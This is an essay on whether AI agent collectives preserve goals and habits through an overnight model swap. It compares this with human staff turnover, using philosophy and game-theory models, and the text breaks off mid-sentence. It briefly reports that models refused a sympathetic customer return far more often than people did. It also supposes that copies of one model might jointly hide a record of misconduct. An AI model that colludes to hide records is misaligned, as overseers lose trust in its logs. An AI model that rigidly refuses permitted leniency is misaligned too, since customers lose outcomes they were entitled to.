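# How replacing every AI model at once differs from human staff turnover

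## How human groups and AI collectives replace their members

Organizations usually outlive the people in them. A court, a hospital or a shop can keep doing roughly the same work, for roughly the same purposes, long after its founders have gone. The members of an AI collective can also be replaced. A collective is several AI agents working together on shared tasks under shared instructions or records. Each agent is a program in which a trained model decides what to do next and acts through tools such as a database or an email account. When the company running a collective moves to a newer model, every member can change on the same night. The collective might then keep its goals more easily or less easily than a human group does, or only to the extent that someone wrote them down.

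Suppose a refund office has ten clerks and a written rule that allows refunds within 30 days of purchase. The clerks also have an unwritten habit of granting refunds to longtime customers who ask on day 41. Each month a new clerk replaces one of the original ten, so after ten months none of them remains. Now suppose instead that the clerks are ten copies of one AI model, and the operator replaces them all with a newer model overnight. Both offices end up with ten new members and the same 30-day rule, but it is less clear whether both would still refund the longtime customer on day 41.

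### How people come and go

Human departures are mostly staggered. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employee Tenure in 2026* (2026), half of American wage and salary workers had been with their employer for at least 4.1 years in January 2026, and 20.6% had been there a year or less. The bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) puts departures in 2025 at an average of 3.3% of jobs a month, so an ordinary workplace keeps about 97 of every 100 workers in a month. These figures are for the whole economy, and a single firm can still lose half its people in a week.

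Customer support, the closest real equivalent to the refund office, has faster turnover. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, cite industry estimates that 60% of contact-centre workers leave each year. In an office of ten, that is six people a year, or one every two months. The invented office loses one clerk a month, twice that rate, but on any given day nine of its ten clerks were also there a month earlier.

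Those nine do much of the teaching. At the software firm that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, managers met each support worker one-to-one every week, perhaps to explain a tax change or suggest a better way to handle frustrated customers. Learning the job took months. Much of what newcomers learn in that time is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people can exercise but cannot fully put into words. The firm had introduced an AI assistant trained on past support conversations, with labels for how each one ended and whether a top performer had handled it. New staff with the assistant did as well after two months as staff without it did after more than six. Transcripts can therefore preserve some tacit knowledge, if someone keeps them and a person or AI system can learn from them.

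Organizations also keep what they have learned in routines, which do not depend on any one person. Levitt and March (1988), in their review *Organizational Learning*, use the term for rules, procedures and conventions, along with the beliefs that support them. Routines can survive "considerable turnover in individual actors". Organizations keep them in rule books and files, and in stories and a shared sense of how things are done. Staff pass them on in writing, by talk and through formal or informal apprenticeship. Levitt and March give the example of police recruits, who usually come to act and think as police officers do, even where that differs from what drew them to the job. They list a large number of newcomers among the conditions that can cause this transfer to fail.

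They also observe in their review that organizations leave much of their experience unrecorded because recording it costs too much, and sometimes declare an exception not to be a precedent, which leaves the rule intact. Both points fit the refund office closely. Leniency on day 41 could easily be such an exception. The file reads "one-off goodwill payment", but the clerks know it was the fifth that month. Somebody with only the file would learn the rule but not that the clerks regularly make exceptions to it.

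Gradual turnover lets existing clerks pass the habit on to new ones. The first newcomer works with nine people who practise it. The tenth never meets an original clerk, but all nine of their colleagues worked with at least one. The habit may change slightly at each of the ten handovers, and each newcomer also brings their own temperament and experience from a previous job. But if a new clerk turns away a customer of twenty years, a colleague can object.

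### What an AI agent consists of

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a triple, A = (M, Σ, P). M is the language model. Σ is the state that the operator keeps outside the model, such as a role description, memories of past work and standing rules. P is the protocol by which the operator specifies the task and lays out the prompt.

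M is defined as a particular model version by its weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model responds. An operator can run any number of instances from one version, each with its own conversation or task. The weights usually do not change while an agent works. Handling a thousand refunds changes a human clerk somewhat, but it leaves an AI agent's weights the same, so anything the agent has gained from the work must be stored outside them.

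Some of it is in the context, the text that the model has in front of it at a given moment. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, stress that this is working space and does not last. What lasts is an external store, and they compare four common kinds. In the refund office these might be:

- the full log of every case;
- the same log cut into pieces, with a search tool that fetches a few at a time;
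- a page of notes that the model itself wrote to summarize the log;
- a table of facts with fixed columns for customer, purchase date and decision.

The habit of leniency could survive in any of these or be lost. Notes omit whatever the model that wrote them passed over. A table with no column for how long each person has been a customer cannot show why the office paid one late claim and refused another.

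Operators assemble an agent's context afresh from several sources. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) lists a system prompt (the standing instructions), files, memory and other material. Some designers put everything distinctive about an agent in its context. *Ada*, the agent in *Measuring What Persists* (2026), runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models, which has no memory of its own between sessions. Every session includes an identity document with eleven explicit values, and nothing in the model's weights is specific to Ada.

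A collective also divides labour among its members. In *Claude Code Swarms*, Osmani (2026) describes teams in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, where a lead agent assigns work to teammates that research, debug and build in parallel.

### A model swap, step by step

A model swap puts a new model version behind an agent and leaves the external store unchanged, so (M, Σ, P) becomes (M′, Σ, P). The edit can be tiny. *Claude Fable 5*, a tutorial from the makers of Swarms, a framework for building groups of agents, calls the switch "a single line change".

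A careful operator does more than edit the line. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, set out a six-phase procedure for moving a long-lived agent to a new model or machine. In the refund office it would run roughly like this:

1. The operator stops taking new cases and blocks the old agents from paying anything further.
2. The operator saves the unfinished cases, the notes and the queue.
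3. Checks confirm that the saved files are complete and that the new system can use them.
4. The operator connects the new model to the payment tools and credentials.
5. Fresh sessions start, and the instructions and notes go into them.
6. After a last round of checks, the new agents receive authority to pay, and work resumes.

The next morning, the 30-day rule, the customer database, the case log and the permissions are unchanged. The old contexts are gone, except for what the operator saved. All ten agents have different weights, which may change anything that depended on the weights alone, including how the agents balance a rule against a sympathetic case, how they interpret an ambiguous note, and what they do when the instructions don't cover a situation. These changes may not trigger an alarm because, as Goyal and Ray point out, the system starts and the database returns results whether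 or not the new model uses them well. Operators tend to expect the reloaded files to preserve the agent, but Kang and colleagues found that this was true for some pairs of models and false for others.

The instructions may also change along with the model. For example, Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models. When both change at once, it is hard to tell which caused a change in behaviour.

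An experiment with a different refund rule gives some idea of how a model's weights can affect its decisions. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) asked people and language models to act as a customer service agent for a shirt company that accepts returns only in original condition. A customer wanted to return a shirt that had arrived torn. Of the human participants, 72.7% would process the return. The models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, refused the vast majority of the time. Across the study's six scenarios, Google's Gemini models were the most flexible, so models with different weights made different decisions under the same policy. All these models are at least a year old, and current ones may well decide differently.

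A learner's prior is what it is inclined to do before it sees any evidence from its predecessors, and much of what happens in the refund office depends on the new model's prior. The old model may have paid on day 41 simply because its training inclined it to, so the store may hold no instruction to do so. Leniency instilled by deliberate training can be lost the same way. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues brought OpenAI models closer to human judgment by further training them on as few as 50 examples of people explaining their decisions. If the office had done this to its old model, the leniency would be in the weights, the one part that a swap removes.

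### All at once, identical and without overlap

Replacing every AI model overnight typically differs from human staff turnover in three ways. All the members change at once, they are copies of one model, and the old members never work alongside the new ones. Operators can arrange the replacement differently.

When a human clerk joins the refund office, nine of the ten clerks are existing staff, but replacing every AI model at once makes all ten agents newcomers. This is the extreme case of the condition under which Levitt and March expect tradition to fail. An operator could instead upgrade one agent a week, and some operators already route requests across several models at a time.

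Copies of one AI model are more likely than independently hired people to all decide the same way. Suppose that three in ten candidates, human or artificial, would read the 30-day rule strictly. Ten clerks hired independently will include about three strict ones, and the chance that all ten are strict is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million. With ten copies of one model, that chance is 30%. The chance that all ten are lenient also rises, from about 3% with the clerks to 70% with the copies. The average number of strict members is the same in both offices, but the copies are either all strict or all lenient. This calculation somewhat overstates the difference, because copies with different notes, roles or cases can decide differently. They still share their inclinations, unless the operator mixes models from several versions or makers.

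Because the old and new agents don't overlap, the new ones cannot ask the old ones anything. An operator could keep the old model running for a month to answer questions, unless its provider retires it sooner. Zhao and Zhao allow only one running copy of an agent to hold authority at a time, because two copies with the same credentials could each act as the sole successor and, in this office, pay the same claim twice. The old agent could still give advice under this rule, as long as it had no power to pay claims.

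### Identity, knowledge and goals

Whether the office survives the swap depends on what has to stay the same. Zhao and Zhao say a persistent agent consists of its identity record, its memory and its code, while the model, the software that runs it and the host machine are all replaceable. It remains the same agent as long as its records can be traced back to the old ones and its authority to act is properly passed on. They use "identity" in a purely functional sense and distinguish this continuity from behaving the same way. By their standard, the refund office can still be the same office after the overnight swap and yet refuse the customer on day 41.

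The new agents may be able to state the 30-day rule and look up how long someone has been a customer, but this knowledge does not determine what they will do. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark for long-lived agents, counts it as a failure when a system correctly recalls a ranking of values and then acts against it. Conversely, an office might lose its whole case log and still pay on day 41 because the new model happens to be lenient.

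Goal continuity means that the collective keeps acting toward the same goals, whatever its members say about them. Checking for it requires watching the collective's decisions and allowing for some variation, since the same agent does not always decide the same way. Kang and colleagues count a change as drift only if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs of the same agent. If the old model, run twice on a hundred late claims, approves 60 and then 62, a new model that approves 61 gives no sign of drift, but one that approves 15 clearly does.

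The office's goal is less clear than it looks. The leniency may have served a real aim of the business, keeping good customers, to which the 30-day rule was only a rough guide. Or the owner may never have approved of it, in which case a strict new model departs from the office's practice but comes closer to what the owner wanted. Goal continuity therefore differs from obedience, and it is not always desirable.

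### Three candidate answers

Replacing every model at once may make it easier for a collective to keep its goals. A group of ten agents goes through one handover instead of ten, all the new agents receive exactly the same instructions, and no strict newcomer can gradually persuade the others. If the new model's inclinations match the old one's, they match in every agent.

The opposite answer is that the swap makes things harder. The old models kept up the habit of paying on day 41 by practising it, and none of them remain after the swap. If the new models misread the notes, they are all likely to misread them the same way, with no longer-serving colleague to notice.

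The remaining answer is that continuity depends entirely on external records, so the office keeps exactly the goals that its records carry forward. This is compatible with either of the other answers, because a habit could survive a swap better or worse than it survives slow retelling from clerk to clerk, depending on how good the records are. It does rule out a goal that persists without any record. If the new model pays on day 41 with no instruction, note or past case in its context to suggest doing so, the records did not carry the habit over, and it most likely came from the new model's training.

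## Philosophical arguments about replacing all members at once

David Hume considered wholesale replacement in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), while disputing the theory that governments hold authority only because their subjects agreed to it. He imagined one human generation dying all at once and another taking its place, as happens with silkworms and butterflies. If the newcomers had sense enough to choose a government, which Hume doubted people ever have, they could agree on one of their own and ignore their ancestors' laws. But because someone dies and someone is born every hour, he argued, the young have to conform to the existing constitution to keep government stable. Hume accepted that every institution changes somewhat, but expected violent innovations to do more harm than good.

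Hume says only that the silkworm generation might start afresh. It might equally read the old laws, like them and keep them. To predict which, one would need to know the newcomers' inclinations, which Hume doesn't describe. He does describe those of real people. Most of them obey out of familiarity and wonder about the reason no more than they wonder about gravity. Those born under a government think they owe it allegiance by birth, and even a usurper's family comes to seem lawful in time. On this account, people conform because they grow up among others who already do.

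A new AI model arrives at the refund office already trained elsewhere, with inclinations of its own, and reads the 30-day rule before its first case. The closest figure in Hume's essay is the foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its laws. Hume calls this the truest kind of tacit consent, but adds that people rely on the foreigner's allegiance much less than on a native's.

Hume's silkworms also differ from the new agents in having no employer. The operator of the refund office reissues the 30-day rule on the night of the swap, so the agents can't choose their own constitution. They have the freedom Hume describes only in cases the instructions don't cover, such as that of the customer on day 41.

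### One member at a time

The German sociologist Georg Simmel took up the same contrast 150 years later in *The Persistence of Social Groups* (1898). He starts from the habit of calling a state or an army the same after every original member has gone. People who are alive together form a group by acting on one another, but this can't connect a group to its past, because influence runs only from earlier members to later ones. Simmel finds several things that help make that connection, including a shared territory, family descent, property that no member may sell, and the fact that members rarely all change at once.

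Simmel illustrates this with letters. A group of five begins as *abcde* and becomes, in turn, *mbcde*, *mncde*, *mnode*, *mnope* and *mnopq*. Each stage shares four of its five members with the one before, but the first and last have none in common. If all five changed at once, he thinks, we could hardly say that the group had kept its identity. The overnight swap in the refund office also replaces every member at once.

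Simmel then warns that calling a change gradual is often a way of avoiding an explanation, because people imagine steps so small that none of them seems to need a cause. Even in his own example, gradualness explains why we regard the group as the same one, but not how entirely different people came to make it up. His verdict on sudden substitution is therefore about when an observer may say "the same group". His example uses letters to stand for members and includes nothing about what *m* learned from *b*.

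Simmel also gives the example of the Catholic clergy. Priests don't pass their office to their children, but enough of them always remain in post to initiate the novices. Members leave only after they have spent enough time with their successors to make the successors fully like them in spirit and tendency. He thinks the same arrangement makes bureaucracies so tenacious.

Gradual replacement and long contact between old and new members usually go together, but they don't have to. The refund office could replace one clerk a month and have every clerk work at home without ever speaking to the others. Its staff list would change exactly as Simmel's letters do, but nobody would pass on the habit of paying on day 41. Or it could hire ten new clerks, seat each beside an old one for six months, and retire all ten old clerks on the same Friday. Although the old clerks all leave at once, the office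 has done what Simmel says the clergy do. It seems much likelier to pay the longtime customer in the second case. If so, a lack of contact threatens a group's goals more than the number of people who leave on one day.

Contact between old and new members doesn't guarantee much continuity either. *Sports Teams and Spacetime Worms*, an article in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes a cricket team founded by journalists at the magazine *Now!*. The magazine folded within two years, but the team carried on, taking in friends of friends. When the article's writer joined, around 1989, a few of the magazine's old staff were still playing. Fifteen years later none were, and little but the name connected the team to its founders. Although newcomers had played alongside older members throughout, they had evidently picked up the cricket but not the connection to the magazine.

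### Members who are easy to replace

Simmel's second claim suggests the opposite about AI collectives. He argues that the more anonymous and impersonal a member is, the more easily another can replace them, and the safer the group. His evidence is the Wars of the Roses, the fifteenth-century English civil wars. The strength of the House of Lords lay in particular noblemen, so a battle that killed half the nobility also removed half the house's strength. The House of Commons did not depend on particular people, and it prevailed. Simmel admits the drawback that individual members matter less.

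Ten copies of a model are about as anonymous as members of a group can be. If an instance fails, the operator starts another from the same weights and loses only what was in the failed instance's context. By Simmel's reasoning, a group of copies should survive losing members better than any human office could.

But his argument requires the incoming member to be about as suitable as the outgoing one. Copies of one model version can replace each other, but copies of the next version may not be suitable replacements. Kang and colleagues found that reloaded files preserve an agent for some pairs of models and not for others, which suggests that suitability depends on the pair. So the copies protect the office against losing its agents one by one, but not against losing all ten at once when the operator retires the version.

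At that point the office resembles a kingdom whose king has just died more than it resembles the House of Commons. Simmel also writes that a gap between rulers is dangerous to the extent that the ruler actually holds the group together, and may hardly matter where the prince reigns without governing. The remedy was to attach authority to the kingship instead of the individual king. A settled kingdom could then tolerate an unfit heir, but a group that was still taking shape needed a leader with very definite personal qualities.

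An AI collective could probably change models safely if its instructions settle nearly every case, because even an unremarkable new model would then be good enough. The new model's qualities matter a great deal when much of the work depends on judgment, as with late claims from good customers.

### What newcomers can inherit

In *The Problem of Generations* (1927), the sociologist Karl Mannheim retold Hume's silkworm story and added the opposite case, a single generation that lives forever with none to follow it. Such a society would never need to pass anything on, but it would have to teach itself to forget. In our society, newcomers arrive all the time and meet the accumulated culture in what Mannheim calls "fresh contact", with more distance from it and new ideas about what to do with it. Something is lost each time, but fresh contact is also how a society drops what it no longer needs.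 An owner who never approved of the leniency on day 41 might be glad to see it dropped.

Mannheim also bears on the idea that continuity depends entirely on external records. He writes that knowledge stored in libraries counts only while people keep using it, either as a conscious guide to action or as experience they have absorbed without noticing. By the same reasoning, a case log doesn't provide continuity if the new agents never consult it or misread it. He adds that people are aware mainly of those parts of their culture that have at some point become a problem. They pass on the rest without reflection, and he thinks it is the more important part. Written records are likely to miss much of it, because people write memos about problems such as a refund dispute and are least likely to write down habits that have never upset anybody.

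Simmel had a related worry about groups that depend on an object. Regiments have fallen apart after losing their standard. When the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem, the loss helped separate the followers of Paul from Judaism, but it drew the Jews of Palestine closer together. Simmel explains that ties among members can take the place of the lost object only if they are strong. A human office that loses its files in a fire still has ten people who remember the cases, but an AI office that loses its log the morning after a swap has only the new model's training to go on.

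Mannheim also distinguishes memories that people acquire for themselves, in real situations, from those they take over from somebody else. He says only the first kind really sticks and has binding power. New agents reading an old log have only the second kind, so the distinction seems at first to count against AI collectives.

The old agents also relied mostly on notes. Work didn't change their weights, so they began each session by reading about cases they could not otherwise recall. Replacing ten AI agents at once therefore destroys very little memory acquired on the job, whereas replacing ten human clerks destroys ten sets of it. The AI collective does lose a particular reader, one that interpreted the same notes in much the same way each time. In this respect, it should withstand wholesale replacement better than a human office would, provided that the new model reads the notes as the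 old one did.

### Whether it is still the same office

Simmel doubted that a group could remain itself through a sudden and complete change of members. The British philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), gives a reason to think that whether a group is still the same one sometimes has no answer. He describes a club that meets regularly for several years and then stops. Some years later, a few of its members form a club with the same name and the same rules. Have they revived the old club or started another just like it? The old rules might settle this if they explain how to reconvene the club or forbid it. But suppose neither the rules nor any law settles it, and the members have no view. Parfit says it is then neither true nor false that this is the same club. He calls the question empty because we already know who met, when, and under what rules, and there is nothing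 further to find out.

Parfit's *The Unimportance of Identity* imagines an operation that replaces some share of a person's cells with exact duplicates, all at once. At 0% the person clearly survives. At 100% many people would say that the result is only a replica. It is hard to believe that a single cell somewhere between 30% and 70% determines whether the person survives. In a second series of cases, the new cells are also less and less like the old ones, until at the far end the surgeons build a copy of Greta Garbo.

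In the refund office, restarting all ten agents from the same weights is like the first series, where cells are replaced with exact duplicates. Moving to a new model belongs in the second series, where it matters both how many agents change and how different the new ones are. Parfit's argument is about persons, but he expects most people to accept it more readily for nations and machines. If it also holds for offices, no particular number of agents replaced overnight marks the point at which the old office ceases to exist.

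*Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change* (Lasagni 2022) describes two main camps in the contemporary debate over whether a group survives changes in its membership. One identifies a group with its members, so when an editor retires from a journal's board, the board afterwards is strictly a different group. The other camp, the structuralists, identifies a group by its roles and the relations between them as well as by the people who fill them, and holds that the same group can have different people over time as long as its structure stays the same.

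In their simple forms, both views imply that a group's survival does not depend on whether its members are replaced gradually or all at once, a difference that seemed so important to Simmel. If a group is defined by its members, neither refund office survives, and the human office had already become a different group when its first clerk left. If it is defined by its structure, both offices survive, because both still have ten agents deciding claims under the same rule.

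Lasagni thinks structuralists can draw finer distinctions, since some structures require a particular person. The band Florence and the Machine has changed its musicians repeatedly, but fans would hesitate to call it the same band without Florence Welch. Structures can also change within limits, and Lasagni suggests looking for those limits in the social facts that set the group up. A refund office would be like the band if, for example, its contract with a retailer named one particular model. In most offices, any model able to do the work could fill the role.

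Football has had to decide in practice whether a club survives when the company running it is replaced. Clubs fail while owing money to players, and then a club with the same name appears under a new company. Football Legal's *Sporting succession of football clubs under the FIFA and CAS jurisprudence* reports that such cases became more common during the financial crisis, and examines whether a creditor can pursue the new club. According to *Who Is Competent To Decide Upon The “Sporting Successor” Of A Football Club?*, the Court of Arbitration for Sport has consistently treated a club as outlasting the companies that run it, so its obligations carry over. Evidence that the club is the same includes its name and crest.

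Here someone answers a question much like Parfit's because they want to be paid. A customer of the refund office could make a similar demand. If an old agent promised on Friday that the money would arrive on Monday, the customer has good reason to insist that Monday's office is the same office that made the promise. Winning that argument would establish what the new agents owe, but it would not make them more inclined to be lenient with the next customer.

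### Decisions that bind later members

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give a more precise account of what could persist. They treat some organized groups as agents in their own right. To be an agent, a group must form judgments and intentions that are consistent over time, and act on them. Majority voting can't guarantee consistent group judgments, even when each voter's own judgments are consistent.

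Suppose three clerks run the refund office by vote, and the office always spends its whole refund budget. Paying one kind of customer more then means raising the budget or paying the others less.

| | March: raise the budget? | June: pay longtime customers more? | September: pay other customers more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk A | No | Yes | No, pay them less |
| Clerk B | No | No, pay them less | Yes |
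| Clerk C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

Each clerk's plan is workable, but the plan produced by their majority votes is impossible because it pays everyone more from the same budget. To act as a single agent, the office must either let its March and June votes decide the September question or reverse one of those votes. If it usually lets earlier votes decide, the office's view in September is no, although two of its three clerks would say yes.

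If all three clerks are replaced in August and the new ones treat the earlier votes as binding, the office's answer in September is still no, whatever the new clerks would have preferred. This holds even if they never met A, B or C. The account therefore doesn't require old and new members to overlap, and at first sight it supports the idea that records are enough.

The newcomers do have to meet two conditions. They must be disposed to follow the procedure, because a group's decisions have no effect except through what its members do. They must also regard the old decisions as their own. Pettit argues that a group agent's members have to think in terms of "we". A clerk who reads that the refund office voted no in March has no reason to act on that decision without also thinking of the office as "us". In a human office, colleagues usually make sure that newcomers meet both conditions. An operator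 can add one line to a new model's instructions saying "you are the refund office, and these are your past decisions", but this can't ensure that the model will give those decisions any weight.

The account doesn't cover the leniency. The clerks paid on day 41 though nobody had ever voted to do so, and unless the office's procedures somehow adopted the practice, it belonged to the clerks and not to the group. List and Pettit's group agent could therefore survive the replacement of every clerk with all its decisions intact and still turn the customer away.

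### The same group with different goals

Group agents can also change their minds. The office could reverse its March vote by the proper procedure and still be the same office. Lasagni mentions fashion houses that switched part of their factories to making surgical gowns and masks during the pandemic. Few people would say that they had become different companies.

Simmel goes further, saying that a group's laws, customs and entire culture may change beyond recognition and we may still call it the same group, as long as everything didn't change at the same moment. So a group that changes gradually can keep its identity while losing every one of its goals. If each of the ten replacement clerks is slightly stricter than the one before, by the tenth month the office refuses everyone on day 41, though it didn't become a different office on any particular day. An overnight swap happens on a known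 date, so the owner can compare a hundred late claims from before it with a hundred from after.

A group's goals can also outlast the group. Simmel describes associations whose rules required that, if they dissolved, their property go to another body with similar purposes rather than to the members. Many French workers' associations of the 1840s had rules against ever dividing their funds, and some pooled them in a joint syndicate. In his view, such rules protect the group's idea, which the receiving body takes over. A refund office could likewise close and leave its rule book, case log and reasons for leniency to another firm. The second firm would be a different group by almost anyone's standard, but it might still pay on day 41 because the first one had.

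Parfit's view of persons suggests why the word "because" matters there. He argues that what we should care about in survival is psychological continuity, and that its cause may not matter. A radio signal that rebuilds someone's mind on Mars could preserve that continuity as well as a night's sleep does. In an office, a written note would then be as good a link as a conversation with a colleague, but there has to be some link. If the new model pays on day 41 only because its makers happened to train it to be generous, the customer gets the same money, but the owner has no reason to expect the model after that to pay.

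## Mathematical models of succession without overlap

A written note can connect an old office to a new one. Philosophy gives no way to calculate how much of a habit the note will preserve, but game theorists, cognitive scientists and organization theorists have built mathematical models for doing so, at least for simple worlds. In most of these models, the old members leave before the new ones start, as in an overnight swap, and newcomers learn about the past only from a record, a message or something their predecessors did.

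### Players who live for one period

Suppose the refund office depends on a warehouse that inspects returned goods. Each month the warehouse can inspect them carefully or skimp, and the office can pay the warehouse promptly or stall. If the warehouse inspects carefully and the office pays promptly, each gains 2. If only one side cheats, by skimping or stalling, it gains 3 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains or loses anything. In any single month, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

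Game theorists call a series of such months a repeated game, and repetition can make cooperation worthwhile. Each side might cooperate until the other cheats, and cheat every month after that. Let δ be the weight that a side gives to next month's results relative to this month's. Cooperating forever is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, or 2/(1 − δ), while cheating is worth 3 now and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as cheating if δ is at least 1/3.

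*A “Super” Folk Theorem for Dynastic Repeated Games* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2006) replaces each long-lived player with a dynasty, a line of people who each play for one period and are then replaced by a successor. The model is meant for firms, political parties and feuding families, which outlast the people who make their decisions. Everyone in a dynasty has the same preferences, and each member cares about successors' payoffs as much as a long-lived player would care about their own future payoffs.

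Theorem 0 in the paper states that if every newcomer can see the whole history of play, the game is equivalent to one between players who never die, with the same payoffs and equilibria. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The proof uses the standard result that long-lived players are in equilibrium if none of them can gain by departing from their strategy once and then returning to it. A player who lives for one period can depart only once. They see the same history and have the same preferences as a long-lived player, so they make the same decision.

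The equivalence holds for any pattern of births and deaths as long as no dynasty dies out, so it makes no difference whether the office replaces its agents one a month or all in one night, or whether old and new agents ever meet. Anderlini and colleagues call this version of the game a straw man and use it only for comparison, but it gives exact conditions under which records are enough: the newcomers must have a complete record and want what their predecessors wanted.

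An operator can keep a nearly complete record by saving every log, but a new model version can still change the agents' preferences overnight. Suppose the old agents gave next month's results a weight of 0.5, which made cooperation worth 4 to them and cheating 3. If the new version gives those results a weight of 0.2, cooperation is worth only 2.5, less than cheating, so the office stalls the warehouse's next invoice even though its agents have read the whole log. A new version might instead give future results more weight than the old one did, or refuse to cheat whatever the payoff, and then the office would treat the warehouse better than before.

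### When only messages survive

The main results of Anderlini and colleagues concern newcomers who can't see the past. All players leave at the end of each period, after sending one private message to their own successors. That message is a newcomer's only information about what happened, and it may be a lie or a mistake.

Cooperation can survive succession without overlap. Any equilibrium between players who never die is still possible if everyone passes on the full history truthfully and every newcomer believes that the others have received the same account. But many new equilibria also appear. If there are three or more dynasties, players care enough about their successors, and the game meets some mild conditions, almost any combination of payoffs that the game allows can arise in equilibrium. In some of these equilibria, every dynasty gets less than it could have guaranteed itself whatever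 the others did.

People who care about their successors put up with this, rather than protect themselves, because a newcomer can't be sure that bad news is true. In one of the equilibria that Anderlini and colleagues construct, a player may receive a message signalling that cooperation has broken down for good. Either somebody really did break the agreement, or the agreement is intact and the predecessor sent the wrong message. Unsure which, the newcomer picks an action that is reasonable given both possibilities but may be a poor one if the breakdown is real. By the end of the period, the others' behaviour has shown that it is real, but the player is about to leave. The player would like the successor to respond properly, but no available message would achieve this, because the successor will also wonder whether the message was a mistake, and the problem repeats in each generation.

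The condition missing here is what Anderlini and colleagues call Inter-Generational Agreement. It requires that players who have watched the others behave don't change their minds about which messages the others received at the start, and that successors begin with the same beliefs about those messages that their predecessors held on leaving. When both parts hold, the dynasties can achieve only what players who never die could also achieve, so each of the new outcomes requires at least one part to fail. In the refund office, the outgoing agent might learn by Friday that the warehouse is skimping in retaliation for an unpaid invoice, and leave a note saying so. On Monday, its replacement might suspect that the note is an error and treat the warehouse as a partner in good standing.

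These theorems show that such outcomes are possible but don't show that they are likely, and the well-behaved equilibria always exist too. The theorems also don't quite describe a model swap, because real agents work for many periods before they are all replaced. Anderlini and colleagues conjecture that similar results would hold if the players were all replaced at once, on a date nobody could predict. An office whose provider may retire its model is in a similar position.

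### Evidence, public notes and staggered arrivals

A case log may not protect newcomers from misleading or doubtful messages, even though it is harder evidence than a private note. *Social Memory, Evidence, and Conflict* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2009) models two countries with the same payoffs for cooperating and cheating as the office and the warehouse, plus a third option, war. If both choose war, each country loses 10. A country that always cheats can never lose more than 8 in a period, so two players who lived forever and remembered everything would not end up in near-constant war.

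In the dynastic version, each leader rules for one period and has two sources on the past: a private message from the previous leader, and imperfect public evidence of what both countries did. If leaders care enough about the future, near-constant war can then be an equilibrium, however precise the evidence. If a leader declines to fight, the other country punishes theirs by dominating it in the next spell of peace. Later leaders of the offending country hear of the refusal but assume the message is mistaken, so they don't expect the punishment, even when the evidence points to it. When they discover the truth, they can't convey it to the next leader. Leaders can rationally ignore the evidence because a message can contain more information. Its sender saw exactly what the other country did, which the public evidence records unreliably.

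Worse information can produce a better result. Anderlini and colleagues also consider leaders who can't observe the other country's current actions directly, so everybody has only the same imperfect evidence about them. Private messages become useless, at least in equilibria where nobody randomizes, so newcomers have to rely on the evidence, and near-constant war is no longer possible. If this carries over to an AI office, private handover notes could do harm even alongside an excellent log, by leading new agents to disregard the log.

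An operator could instead let every new agent read every handover note. Anderlini and Lagunoff (2005), in *Communication in dynastic repeated games*, found that public messages can fully replace memory if players send them simultaneously and sending them doesn't lower anyone's payoff. With three or more players, newcomers can identify a single liar by comparing the reports. In less favourable conditions, outgoing players have reasons to conceal past misconduct, for instance to spare their successors a punishment. Anderlini and Lagunoff conclude that the only remedy is a "neutral historian", a player who checks the others' reports and has nothing to gain or lose from doing so. If players report one after another and reporting lowers their payoffs even slightly, they can sustain only the payoffs they would get if they met just once.

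Anderlini and Lagunoff also model a case in which past play leaves a record that the outgoing players can hide only if they all agree. This rules out punishments that would leave every player worse off, because the players would all prefer to hide the offence. Ten copies of one model might reach such an agreement more easily than ten clerks hired independently, but an operator can prevent a cover-up by not letting the agents edit the log.

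Adding public notes doesn't solve the problem with private ones. All the bad equilibria in the 2006 paper still exist when players also receive public messages, because players can ignore the public messages. An operator who wants the benefit of public notes would have to stop agents from leaving private ones.

In all these games, everyone leaves together. *Organizations and Overlapping Generations Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 2001) studies something closer to human staff turnover, in which no two people active at the same time started together. Each new manager has the same preferences as the one they replace, but saw nothing that happened before they arrived. Folk theorems show that patient, long-lived players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure alone. This is no longer true in many games where newcomers have no memory of earlier play, even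 though their arrivals are staggered.

Talking to successors can make up for the missing memory. But if talking takes any effort, it does so only when managers care about the people who replace them, because someone who is about to leave gains nothing personally from spending an afternoon on handover notes. The published version, Lagunoff and Matsui's *Organizations and overlapping generations games* (2004), adds that cooperation can continue at a steady level if managers' messages are public and either communication takes little enough effort or managers care enough about their successors. This cooperation depends on unusual sanctions, which successors sometimes carry out long after both the offender and the victim have left. Without such sanctions, concern for successors can even destroy cooperation that would otherwise have been possible.

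An AI office has an advantage here, because the operator can order the outgoing agents to write notes. But the managers in Lagunoff and Matsui's model, like the members of Anderlini's dynasties, inherit their predecessors' preferences. Staggering the arrival of agents from a new version doesn't give them the old version's preferences.

### Learning a norm from a predecessor's behaviour

Members of a dynasty know what they want and are unsure only about the past. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) models newcomers who must infer the norm itself from what their predecessors did. In iterated learning, each learner observes the previous one's behaviour, infers the rule behind it and acts on that rule, which provides the evidence for the next learner. The paper is about language, but its mathematics applies to any rule that people can infer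 from behaviour.

Suppose the refund office could follow either a lenient norm of paying longtime customers who claim late or a strict norm of refusing them. The founders are lenient. Every later generation starts with a prior probability of 0.2 that the office is lenient. Agents of either kind depart from their norm in one case out of ten, and each generation sees a single decision by its predecessor. The whole office counts as one learner because its ten copies all decide the same way.

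Bayes' rule gives the new generation's belief after it has seen that decision:

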